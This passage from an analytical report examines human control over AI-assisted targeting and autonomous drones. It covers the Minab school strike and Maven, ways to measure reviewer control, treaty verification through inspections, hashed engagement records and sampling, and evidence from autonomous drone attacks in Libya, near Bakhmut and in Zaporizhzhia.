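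Targets found during the war are more worrying because planners have not had years to study them. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 19 to 32 people a day, which again is not many. Yet Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the time for review was "exceedingly small", though he gave no figure (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

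### The school at Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the American attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. A fence had separated them since sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to the Pentagon's preliminary findings in Defense One (2026).

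Early accounts attributed the error to people rather than software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Bloomberg later attributed a larger role to Maven, according to EconoTimes. It reported that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended attacking it, and that some staff trusted the recommendation too much. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

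These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct a record, software turned the record into a recommendation, and reviewers accepted it. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its findings as of 26 November, so it is uncertain how much each failure contributed.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. If he is right, the attack on the school would have satisfied a rule requiring a person to approve each target. A minimum review time might not have saved the children, because a reviewer could have spent half an hour confirming that the building matched the outdated record.

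### Measuring control

An army could assess whether its reviewers are in control by measuring how long they take to make each decision, how often they reject a target, what they know from sources other than the software, and whether they can stop an attack, but all four measures can be misleading.

Software could log the time per decision, but a reviewer may study a target for a week before opening the file and approving it in five seconds, or may leave a file open for an hour while away from the desk. Averages can also hide how unevenly a unit divides its time. A unit that spent ten seconds on each of 950 targets and half an hour on each of another 50 would average about 100 seconds per target. That is longer than the 1.44 minutes in the first calculation, even though the unit would have barely looked at 95% of its targets.

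A rejection rate of zero would be suspicious, but a higher rate does not prove that reviewers are examining the targets. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 50. One studies the files, while the other rejects every twentieth target without reading its file.

| | Targets rejected | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
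| Careful reviewer | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewer who rejects every twentieth target | 50 | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average |

Their rejection rates are both 5%. If a treaty set a minimum rate, a unit could meet it in the second reviewer's way.

Rejecting a machine's output can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

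It would be better to measure how many errors reviewers catch. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment in which clinicians in a simulated ward received some unsafe AI recommendations, such as a dramatic increase in a drug dose. Researchers recorded whether the clinicians rejected the advice or asked a senior colleague for help. An army could run a similar test by including schools and ambulances among the proposed targets in an exercise, at the pace it expects in war. The September report asks states to take measures against automation bias, and a test like this would make that request more specific.

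The test would have to be large. If a team catches all of 20 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a team that misses 14% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, the team would have to catch about 300 in a row. Reviewers may also be more alert when they know about the test, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

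Independent information means evidence that does not come from the source the software used. The number of sources is a poor measure of it, because ten databases that copy one old record contain only one piece of evidence. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, but that count doesn't show how many were independent. At Minab, a search of Iranian business listings would have found the school, according to Albergotti, who cites Reuters.

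A 2019 strike in Syria shows how hard it can be to get a second source during an operation. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

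A reviewer may have the formal power to abort an attack but no time to use it, or she may know that her superiors will punish her for delays. Exercises can test how often an order to stop reaches the weapon before impact. They should also establish what happens if the reviewer does nothing, since a system that attacks unless somebody objects gives a tired person much less control than one that waits for approval. Even if she can reliably stop an attack, she is unlikely to do so when she has no reason to doubt the target.

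### Training and better interfaces

Supporters of decision-support systems reply that training and good design can restore control. The West Point experiment is good evidence for the claim about training. Cadets, who study AI in their courses, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They also switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing. This suggests that they had learned to match their trust to a machine's record.

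However, the experiment cannot show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, the civilians had answered the survey three years earlier, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed it. The exercise took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test how people perform in the tenth hour of a shift. It also tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed what the machine had missed. Kahn and colleagues add that good individual judgement would not help if an army's standing procedures required staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted.

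They cite research showing that the best interfaces make people question a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, so a screen that gives reasons for each target is not necessarily safer. It may also matter whether people form their own judgment before seeing the machine's. In the aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they received any advice, but Maven's yellow box appears before the analyst has formed an opinion. An interface could ask her to classify the object before showing her the machine's label, though an army that bought the software for its speed might not accept the delay.

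American officials, Palantir and Central Command made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World. The platform can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. The military has also strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. These changes address the right problem, but the Pentagon has not published error rates from before and after, and Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

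Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He said that armies rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. Central Command had specialists in civilian harm, but they did not assess the Minab site before the attack. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

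## Checking compliance through inspections and records

A rival government has to judge from outside whether people control the weapons it faces. It cannot test the other army's reviewers by hiding schools and ambulances among the targets in an exercise, as that army can. Most of what it wants to know concerns software, orders and what someone does in a few seconds at a console. Looking at the drone helps little. Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that autonomy may lie only in the drone's control software, and Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that it may be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon.

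Altmann, a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, thinks a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, mounting points under the wings and machine guns. But around 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote, and he did not expect them to give these up soon. Under a rule requiring human control, inspectors could not see the difference between a weapon that complies and one that does not.

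### Showing enough without showing too much

A government that keeps the rule could in principle prove it by letting its rival look at everything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments seldom do. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. In each period the watcher has a probability, τ, of catching a secret effort, and the first state can raise τ by letting inspectors in. An agreement that relies on inspections has to meet two requirements:

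- Transparency: τ must be high enough that cheating does not pay. Call the lowest such value τ_min.
- Security: τ must be low enough that the watcher would not rather attack, or arm itself, using what its inspectors have learned. Call the highest such value τ_max.

The two states can agree only if τ_min is no higher than τ_max. If spying alone gives a τ above τ_min, as it did with battleships, they do not need inspectors.

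In the model, τ_max exists only because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. If inspections revealed nothing else, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

Iraq in the 1990s is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. To confirm that Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which hid the programmes. The same office protected Saddam while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved these sensitive sites. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Similarly, a government that refuses to show inspectors its drones' code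 may still be complying with a rule on human control.

This account of Iraq relies heavily on one scholar's work, but British cabinet papers from the early 1930s record a similar fear. Britain resisted arms inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks had run down, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Negotiators can sometimes use instruments to check compliance without exposing the design of permitted weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on medium-range nuclear missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. In the treaty they later signed, the United States and the Soviet Union settled for much narrower access. They also agreed on a sensor at one factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing how the permitted ones worked. *AI Researchers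 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another detector that experts built for the same treaty, which measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking SS-25, and adds that AI has no comparable method.

Autonomous drones do badly on both requirements. The minimum τ is high because an army can make the forbidden change quickly and without altering how the drone looks from outside. The maximum τ is low because examining the evidence would also expose valuable secrets. For example, an inspector who learns which shapes a drone's software mistakes for a tank also learns how to build a decoy.

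### Exchanging weapons reviews

The least intrusive check would be for governments to exchange summaries of their legal reviews of new weapons. Human Rights Watch reminded the expert group in January 2026 that many states already have a legal duty to carry out such reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, sees a strong incentive for states to share information about the reviews because they require expensive tests.

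The American directive gives an idea of what a useful summary could contain. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version, reviews the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The directive calls for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and for evidence that the weapon completes its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology. The directive also requires senior review for many autonomous weapons, including those with a second mode in which a person picks the targets.

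Such a summary would show a rival which weapons have an autonomous mode and what limits the designers tested. Inspecting the outside of a drone could not reveal either.

Conn and colleagues suggest splitting the information between two databases. A public one would list capabilities such as facial recognition, along with the programming techniques behind each and its known risks. A second, probably secret, would cover a single weapon and record its components, the training its operators need and the people responsible at each stage of its life. The public database would give governments a common vocabulary for their reviews, but most of what an inspector needs would be in the second.

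A review also describes the weapon before anyone uses it. The American directive requires new approval when a weapon's algorithms "substantially differ" from those already approved, but the Pentagon decides what counts as substantial. A rival state has to take the summary on trust. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) call such self-reporting "demonstrated compliance", as opposed to "verified compliance", which an independent body can confirm. Even self-reporting is more than many agreements have, since nearly 40% of the 128 they examined include no oversight at all.

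*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous military system together with the exact state of its AI model, and tying the weapons review to that state. It leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, but the idea would carry over to them. An inspector could then ask a drone unit whether the version it is using is the one its lawyers reviewed.

### Inspecting designs and software

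Inspectors can open a drone and examine its cameras, radios and processors. A drone with no sensor that could pick out a target cannot search for one, so a design inspection can show that some weapons comply. It can rarely establish a breach, because many piloted drones carry the same parts as autonomous ones.

To learn more, the inspectors would have to search the software for any route from "the sensor recognises a target" to "the weapon fires" that does not pass through a human command. In ordinary code this is slow but often possible. The part that recognises targets is harder to inspect because it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that nobody can read like instructions. The 2026 paper on AI researchers and arms control finds that techniques for analysing such networks are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

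Altmann expects armed forces to reject such an inspection as far too intrusive. He observes that even if they allowed it and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the armed forces could quickly upload a software version that attacks autonomously. He concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself.

Inspectors could use a cryptographic hash to detect changes in software without reading it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. If a government deposited the hash of the version its lawyers had reviewed, an inspector could compute the hash of the software on a particular drone and compare the two.

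A match would show that the unit had the reviewed version that day, but not what that version does or which setting the unit uses in combat. The inspector would need her own trusted means of reading the drone's memory, since she could hardly rely on the drone's report about itself. Armies update their software constantly in a war, so a mismatch might mean only that somebody had fixed a navigation fault.

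More ambitious cryptography might one day prove that a program obeys a rule without revealing the program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers large AI models, not weapons, considers similar proofs. It notes that earlier work on them did not keep a model's architecture private, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

In a statement for the record in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that the expert group's report must not be taken to oblige states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, according to a United Nations transcript. She added that the report should not affect states' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities. Türkiye's worry is therefore partly commercial. For example, a foreign inspector who read the source code of the Turkish Kargu drone might pass it to a competitor.

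The statement binds nobody else, but it shows how little room there is for inspections that depend on reading code. It does not rule out any check that can be done without the code, such as exchanging review summaries, comparing hashes or watching a drone perform.

A state buying a weapon may be able to check more about it than a rival state could. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a proposal for African governments, which often cannot check what suppliers tell them about targeting software. Sellers would have to declare autonomous functions and give access to test evidence, and buyers would verify the sellers' claims at delivery and after updates. Regional assessors could examine sensitive systems under controlled access, which would spread the cost. The article cites a count of 167 drone systems "with autonomous features" that the African Union and 19 African countries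 acquired between 2000 and 2024, though those features do not necessarily include choosing targets.

The customer has the advantage of being able to suspend or end the contract. But its tests would show only what the product does, so a neighbouring country could not learn from them how the customer's soldiers use it.

Other proposals would monitor the computers used to develop the software rather than the software itself. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports the idea of tracking how much computing power each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. This could work for very large models, whose computing use is measurable. It is poorly suited to checking human control, because a small drone's targeting software can run on a light processor and draw on open-source AI. Tracking computing power also would not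 show whether a person approved an attack.

### How many drones inspectors would have to open

Suppose an army declares 100,000 drones and inspectors may pick any of them at random. Secretly, 1,000 of the drones, or 1%, carry forbidden software. The chance that any one drone is clean is 0.99, so the chance that n drones are all clean is about 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one violator, the inspectors need:

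0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Inspectors therefore have to open 299 drones. That number hardly changes with the size of the stock, as long as the stock is much larger than the sample, so they would need to open about the same number for an army with millions of drones.

However, inspectors must also recognise the forbidden software when they see it. If they recognise only one violator in five, the chance of detecting a violator in each inspection falls from 0.01 to 0.002. The condition becomes 0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so they need 1,497 inspections.

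| Share of drones that break the rule | Inspections needed if every violator is recognised | Inspections needed if one in five is recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 |

At two hours for each drone, 1,497 inspections would take ten people about 37 working days. At the rate President Zelensky gave in July 2026, Ukraine would build another million drones in that time. Inspectors can repeat the exercise but cannot do it continuously. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check the computers used for AI, warns that visits to data centres likewise take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

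Deterring a government takes much less than 95% confidence. In the repeated game in which a yearly detection rate of 11% was enough to prevent cheating, inspectors who recognise every violator would need 12 random inspections a year, and those who recognise one in five would need 59. Where heavy jamming raised the required rate to 39%, they would need 50 and 247 respectively, and a modest team could carry out even the largest of these numbers.

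The calculation rests on assumptions that may not hold. A sample covers only the stock inspectors draw it from, so it cannot reveal drones that the army never declared. The formula also does not apply if the host chooses which drones to bring out. A smaller breach is easier to miss. If only 500 drones broke the rule, 299 perfect inspections would miss all of them about 22% of the time, and 500 autonomous drones could still do a great deal of damage.

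Even a perfect result would hold only until the next update, which could turn all 299 clean drones into violators overnight.

### Watching exercises

Inspectors who cannot read the software could watch what the weapons do. Altmann wants states to accept inspections of their bases and observers at their manoeuvres. European governments have agreed to similar observation of conventional forces under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency. Altmann also wants states to exchange photographs and basic data on their remotely operated weapons, including their size, so that observers can recognise them.

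Comparing the number of operators with the pace of attacks can help observers judge whether people controlled the weapons. Suppose six operators control 60 drones, which attack 40 vehicles in one minute. Each operator would have had to choose a target about every nine seconds, so either the software chose the targets or the operators barely looked at them. Altmann lists similar signs of a breach in combat, including reactions that seem too fast for a human and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could direct.

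Observers at an exercise could also ask the host to cut a drone's radio link after launch, to see whether the drone breaks off its attack, continues to a target its pilot had already chosen, or finds a new one. Only the last would clearly break a rule that a person must choose each target. But the host would show its rival how its drones cope with jamming, one of the things it most wants to hide.

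An exercise in which observers see no violations is weak evidence of compliance, since the army knows it is being watched and can leave the autonomous mode switched off. Observers are more likely to catch careless violations than deliberate ones. They would still see whether operators have trained to approve targets properly, and an army that never practises human control in peacetime is unlikely to manage it in combat.

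Test ranges may reveal more than exercises. Altmann and Mark Gubrud, then a researcher at Princeton, argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing in their autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they also propose routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make and store these weapons. They expect national intelligence services to detect any forbidden activity large enough to be a strategic threat.

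That argument is weaker now. Armies may now legally test drones that navigate by themselves or follow a target the pilot has selected, and these flights look much like tests of a drone that selects its own target. Armies at war can also try new software thousands of times without visiting a test range. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military factories, to check for especially powerful new weapons, could be ready in two to four years. It expects the main barriers to be a lack of political will and the secrets such visits would expose.

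### Recording each engagement

Altmann reports that an American national commission on AI judged arms control for AI-enabled weapons to be "currently technically unverifiable". He proposes checking after each attack who controlled it, instead of trying to prove in advance what a weapon can do. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) set out the method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other academics. Altmann's 2024 article updates the method.

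They designed it for a treaty that lets people fire weapons by remote control but requires a human decision for each attack. It works in six steps:

1. The operator's console saves the pictures and data she saw, a video of her hands on the controls, the commands she gave, and codes that identify her and her commander. The codes could be stored in physical keys that each of them must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work.
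2. The weapon saves its own record of the launch or shot, with the time.
3. A "glass box" at the console computes a hash of the record from just before the target was selected until the order to attack, and stores it with the time of the order. The box has this name because its hardware and software are open for anyone to examine, unlike those of a black box. The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier".
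4. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, as evidence that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time, collect the identifiers and check that the boxes work. The army keeps the full records.
6. Later, the organisation asks for the full record of a particular attack, computes its hash and compares the result with the deposited one.

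In the 2013 version, the organisation asks for a record only when it has enough evidence to suspect a breach. Altmann's update would also let it pick records at random. He expects it to wait until the information no longer affects the fighting, which would take some months and probably not much more than a year.

Suppose an operator selects a tank at 14:03:22 and orders the attack at 14:03:25, and the weapon fires at 14:03:31. Her army later discovers that a civilian lorry was parked beside the tank, and edits the video to remove the lorry. The edited file no longer matches the deposited hash, so the treaty organisation catches the change. If the weapon's box had instead recorded the shot at 14:03:20, before the order, the order could not have caused it.

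This method balances transparency and security much better than software inspection does. The army shows no code, and it shows pictures of an attack only on request and once the information is old. Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible compared with that of the weapons, because armed forces already record their remote-control attacks. That is plausible for a large aircraft like the Reaper but doubtful for small drones made by the million, since under the 2013 version states would have to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation, and inspectors would have to visit the boxes.

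Gubrud and Altmann also say that anyone who stole the organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the database also stores the times when each console ordered an attack. A thief could use those times to work out how busy each unit was, and perhaps when it was running short of drones. Collecting the identifiers some weeks late would reduce the problem but would also give an army longer to tamper with the boxes.

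The method would need to change if a rule let people exercise control by limiting a mission, as the September report does. A single order could cover several attacks that nobody approves individually. Before launch, the army could deposit a hash of the order, which would specify the permitted area, duration and types of target. Inspectors could later compare the order with the weapon's record of where and when it fired. The hash would expose any change the commander had made to the limits to fit the result.

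### What the fingerprint leaves open

A hash can show whether a record has been changed since the hash was computed, but not whether the record was true in the first place. If an army feeds false pictures or staged video into the record before the glass box seals it, the hash will protect the false version. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating robots in general, says that the hashes it uses are evidence that a document existed at a certain time and has not changed, but cannot show that the test the document describes was valid.

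Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. An operator might lend somebody her key, or a program might press the button for her. *A-Tag* (2026) describes a method that could help with the second problem, although it was not designed for weapons. A device checks that a live person is present, then adds a digital signature to a file. The signature deliberately does not identify the person. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and would let an army designate classes of engagement in which several officers must each separately approve the use of force.

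Neither method can show that anyone thought about the target. If the army had recorded the approval of the strike on the Minab school in this way, the file might have been authentic and complete and shown a real officer approving a strike on a building that the database listed as a military site. She would have had to do more to meet Gubrud and Altmann's own standard, which requires a commander to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and to hold fire otherwise.

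The records would at least help outsiders judge how carefully people review targets. Timestamps would show whether an operator had approved 50 targets in ten minutes, and the saved images would show what she could have noticed.

A missing record is harder to deal with than a false one, because an attack that nobody logged leaves no hash to compare. The second glass box is meant to catch such attacks by detecting the shot itself, but it cannot do so on a weapon that the army never registered. Inspectors could compare the number of identifiers with the number of weapons used. If an army has used up 10,000 attack drones and deposited 9,400 identifiers, the other 600 drones may have crashed, been shot down by the enemy, or attacked without a person in control, but the army can attribute every one of them to a crash or enemy fire.

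Drones that destroy themselves on impact make this worse, because the weapon's own box is lost too. Altmann proposes that, just before the attack, the drone send its data to the control station, where the glass box would compute both hashes. But that requires a working radio link when the drone is closest to the enemy's jammers. Even an honest army would lose many records to jamming, so a dishonest one could use jamming as an excuse for records it never made. A drone on a fibre-optic cable avoids the problem because its link works until impact. If the pilot locks a drone onto a target before the signal fails, the record of the lock may be enough, because locking on was the human decision.

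A treaty would therefore need a rule about missing records. If it treated every missing record as a breach, an army that had lost half its radio links would be accused of hundreds of violations. But if the treaty ignored missing records, the army could stop recording the attacks it wanted to hide. One compromise would be to open an inquiry when a unit loses far more records than neighbouring units facing the same jamming.

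### Opening the records

The sampling calculation also applies to records. If 1% of an army's recorded attacks broke the rule and the files show it plainly, opening 299 files at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If reviewers would recognise only one violation in five, they have to open 1,497 files for the same chance of finding one. Records have an important advantage over drone inspections, because an update installed the night after an inspection can make a compliant drone break the rule but cannot change who ordered a past attack.

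Random selection is also useful because a treaty organisation that opens files only after a complaint will mostly see attacks that someone survived to report. The organisation must still consider complaints, because they can point to attacks that were never logged. Altmann proposes collecting witness accounts and searching the internet for signs of a breach, and investigators may also have wreckage to examine.

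The organisation has to be trustworthy. Coe and Vaynman observe that a neutral monitor could in principle remove the trade-off between transparency and security by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state complied. In practice, a state may fear that the monitor is biased or that its enemy has placed spies in it, as the United States reportedly did among the inspectors in Iraq. Under the logging method, the monitor holds little worth stealing until it asks for a file, and even then the army could limit what it reveals to the details relevant to the inquiry. The army could still refuse, perhaps by saying that the enemy had bombed the server, which would sometimes be true in a long war.

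States could try the method before they agree on a treaty. Altmann suggests that they could voluntarily deposit hashes with a trusted intermediary. A government accused of using autonomous weapons could then publish its recording of an attack, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it. Governments with good records would benefit immediately, even if their rivals didn't take part. The boxes and the software that connects them still need development and testing, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet systematically studied how a state might cheat and how to stop it.

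## Finding breaches from evidence on the battlefield

Even if an army refuses to open its records, its weapons leave evidence where they land. Investigators can collect wreckage, compare it with recordings of radio traffic and interview people who took part. They may try to establish three separate things, which news reports often treat as one.

| Finding | What it means | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
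| Capability | The weapon could select and attack targets by itself | Cameras and processors in the wreckage, recovered software, manuals, tests on an unexploded example |
| Use | Software selected the target in this attack | A missing antenna, radio recordings, the weapon's log or video, an operator's account |
| Inadequate control | The people who launched the weapon lacked the control that the rule requires | The order, the limits on area and time, what the commander knew about civilians, whether anyone could recall the weapon |

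A wreck may be enough to prove that a drone could choose its own targets but reveal little about whether it did, because some drones can fly with or without a pilot. Radio silence can also be weak evidence, because jamming may cut the link to a piloted drone after the pilot has locked on. Suppose an army launches 1,000 attack drones, of which 50 choose their own targets and 950 have pilots. If all 50 are silent in the last seconds of flight, and jamming has silenced 380 of the piloted drones by then, only 50 of the 430 silent drones, or about 12%, chose their own targets.

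A drone built without an antenna is a much better sign of autonomy. If investigators find no antenna in the wreckage of all 50 autonomous drones and of 10 piloted ones whose antennas the blast destroyed, the autonomous share of drones with no antenna found rises to 50 out of 60, or 83%. Investigators would still have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, which can replace the antenna, and a flight to fixed coordinates, which needs no link because a person chose the target before launch. They would probably need the drone's software to rule out fixed coordinates.

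### Libya, 2020

The first case to make headlines came from a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes an offensive that the Tripoli government announced on 27 March 2020 and fought with Turkish help against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or" by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small quadcopter. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

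This wording is much better evidence that the weapons could attack autonomously than that they did. The "or" makes it unclear which weapons made the attacks, and a drone that does not require a connection may still have had one. The sentence about connectivity may not refer to the Kargu-2 in particular, since it follows a mention of "other loitering munitions". The panel's list of weapons delivered to the government's side also includes a Harpy, an Israeli munition developed in the 1980s that searches for enemy radars by itself.

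To show that Turkey had broken the arms embargo, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya only had to show that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 drone to Libya, not how the drone chose its targets. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remnants of a Kargu-2 were found there, but that it was unclear who had deployed the drones. The panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN mission reports, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary, and the pandemic restricted its travel. The account includes no log or operator's testimony showing how any Kargu-2 chose a target.

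The panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, although Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) took its report to imply that soldiers had probably died. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reprints a 2021 article from The Verge that took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. In the panel's report, the phrase describes losses of Pantsir air-defence systems. In the Verge article, Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

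STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone attacks autonomously. According to the EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and STM's marketing describes machine-learning software that can respond to vehicles and people. The marketing is good evidence of what the drone can do, but neither it nor the denial proves what happened on the road out of Tripoli.

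### Near Bakhmut, about 2024

The evidence from Ukraine is almost the reverse. A participant described the use of autonomous drones, but nobody has published physical evidence. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and the Ukrainians concluded from what they saw that the ten quadcopters had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

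Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. It treats the story as unconfirmed. Wilkins overstates the evidence in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, because the confirmation comes only from the drone's maker.

Kokhanovskyy's account has some value as evidence, because a person involved in a test may know which mode the drones were in, something an outsider can rarely discover from wreckage. But he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He also makes drones and has a commercial reason to describe them as deadly, so his account is not quite a confession against his own interest. The deaths were also inferred from pictures taken later, and other weapons on that front might have killed the same soldiers. To support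 his account, investigators would want the video from the piloted drones, the software and the launch records.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site in exile, sets out the evidence. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined wreckage from the fatal drone and from other drones of the same type, the Molniya. They concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, for four main reasons:

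- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- Each drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so experts could view its stored images of the terrain and examine its code, which they said showed the types of target it had learned to recognise and attack.

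The code is the most important evidence of whether a drone selected its own target. A camera and terrain images may serve only to keep the drone on course to a point its operator has chosen. Software that recognises targets and steers towards them is much stronger evidence that the machine made the final choice. The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then picked an object there, such as a propane tank.

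Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. According to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026), Ukraine's domestic intelligence service showed the American reporters two damaged guidance systems with recognisable Jetson parts. Air-defence officials told them that a drone with such a system had caused the deaths. The reporters could confirm that the computers existed and photographed them, but they relied on Ukrainian officials and experts for the link to the fatal drone and the reading of its code. The newspaper's article did not show the fatal drone's wreckage. Publishing the code, or letting a neutral laboratory examine the module, would make the case much stronger.

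It is also unclear how far the software's choice of target caused the deaths. The Insider, another Russian outlet, reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before it reached its intended target. If so, the software did not mistake three people for a propane tank. It may have chosen a tank correctly and then flown the drone badly, or the drone may have crashed before the software chose anything. The flight log, if the module kept one, could show which happened.

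Despite these doubts, this is the best-supported of the three cases. The evidence for capability is strong, and the evidence for autonomous use is good, though investigators from outside Ukraine should test it.

### How long disclosure took

| Attack | Public disclosure | Delay | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, from late March 2020 | 8 March 2021 | About a year | A UN panel |
| Near Bakhmut, about mid-2024 | 10 June 2026 | About two years | The drone maker |
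| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | 24 August 2026 | Seven weeks | Ukrainian officials and experts, through a newspaper |

The Libyan passage took even longer to have any effect. It went unnoticed in a 548-page document until New Scientist spotted it at the end of May 2021, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021).

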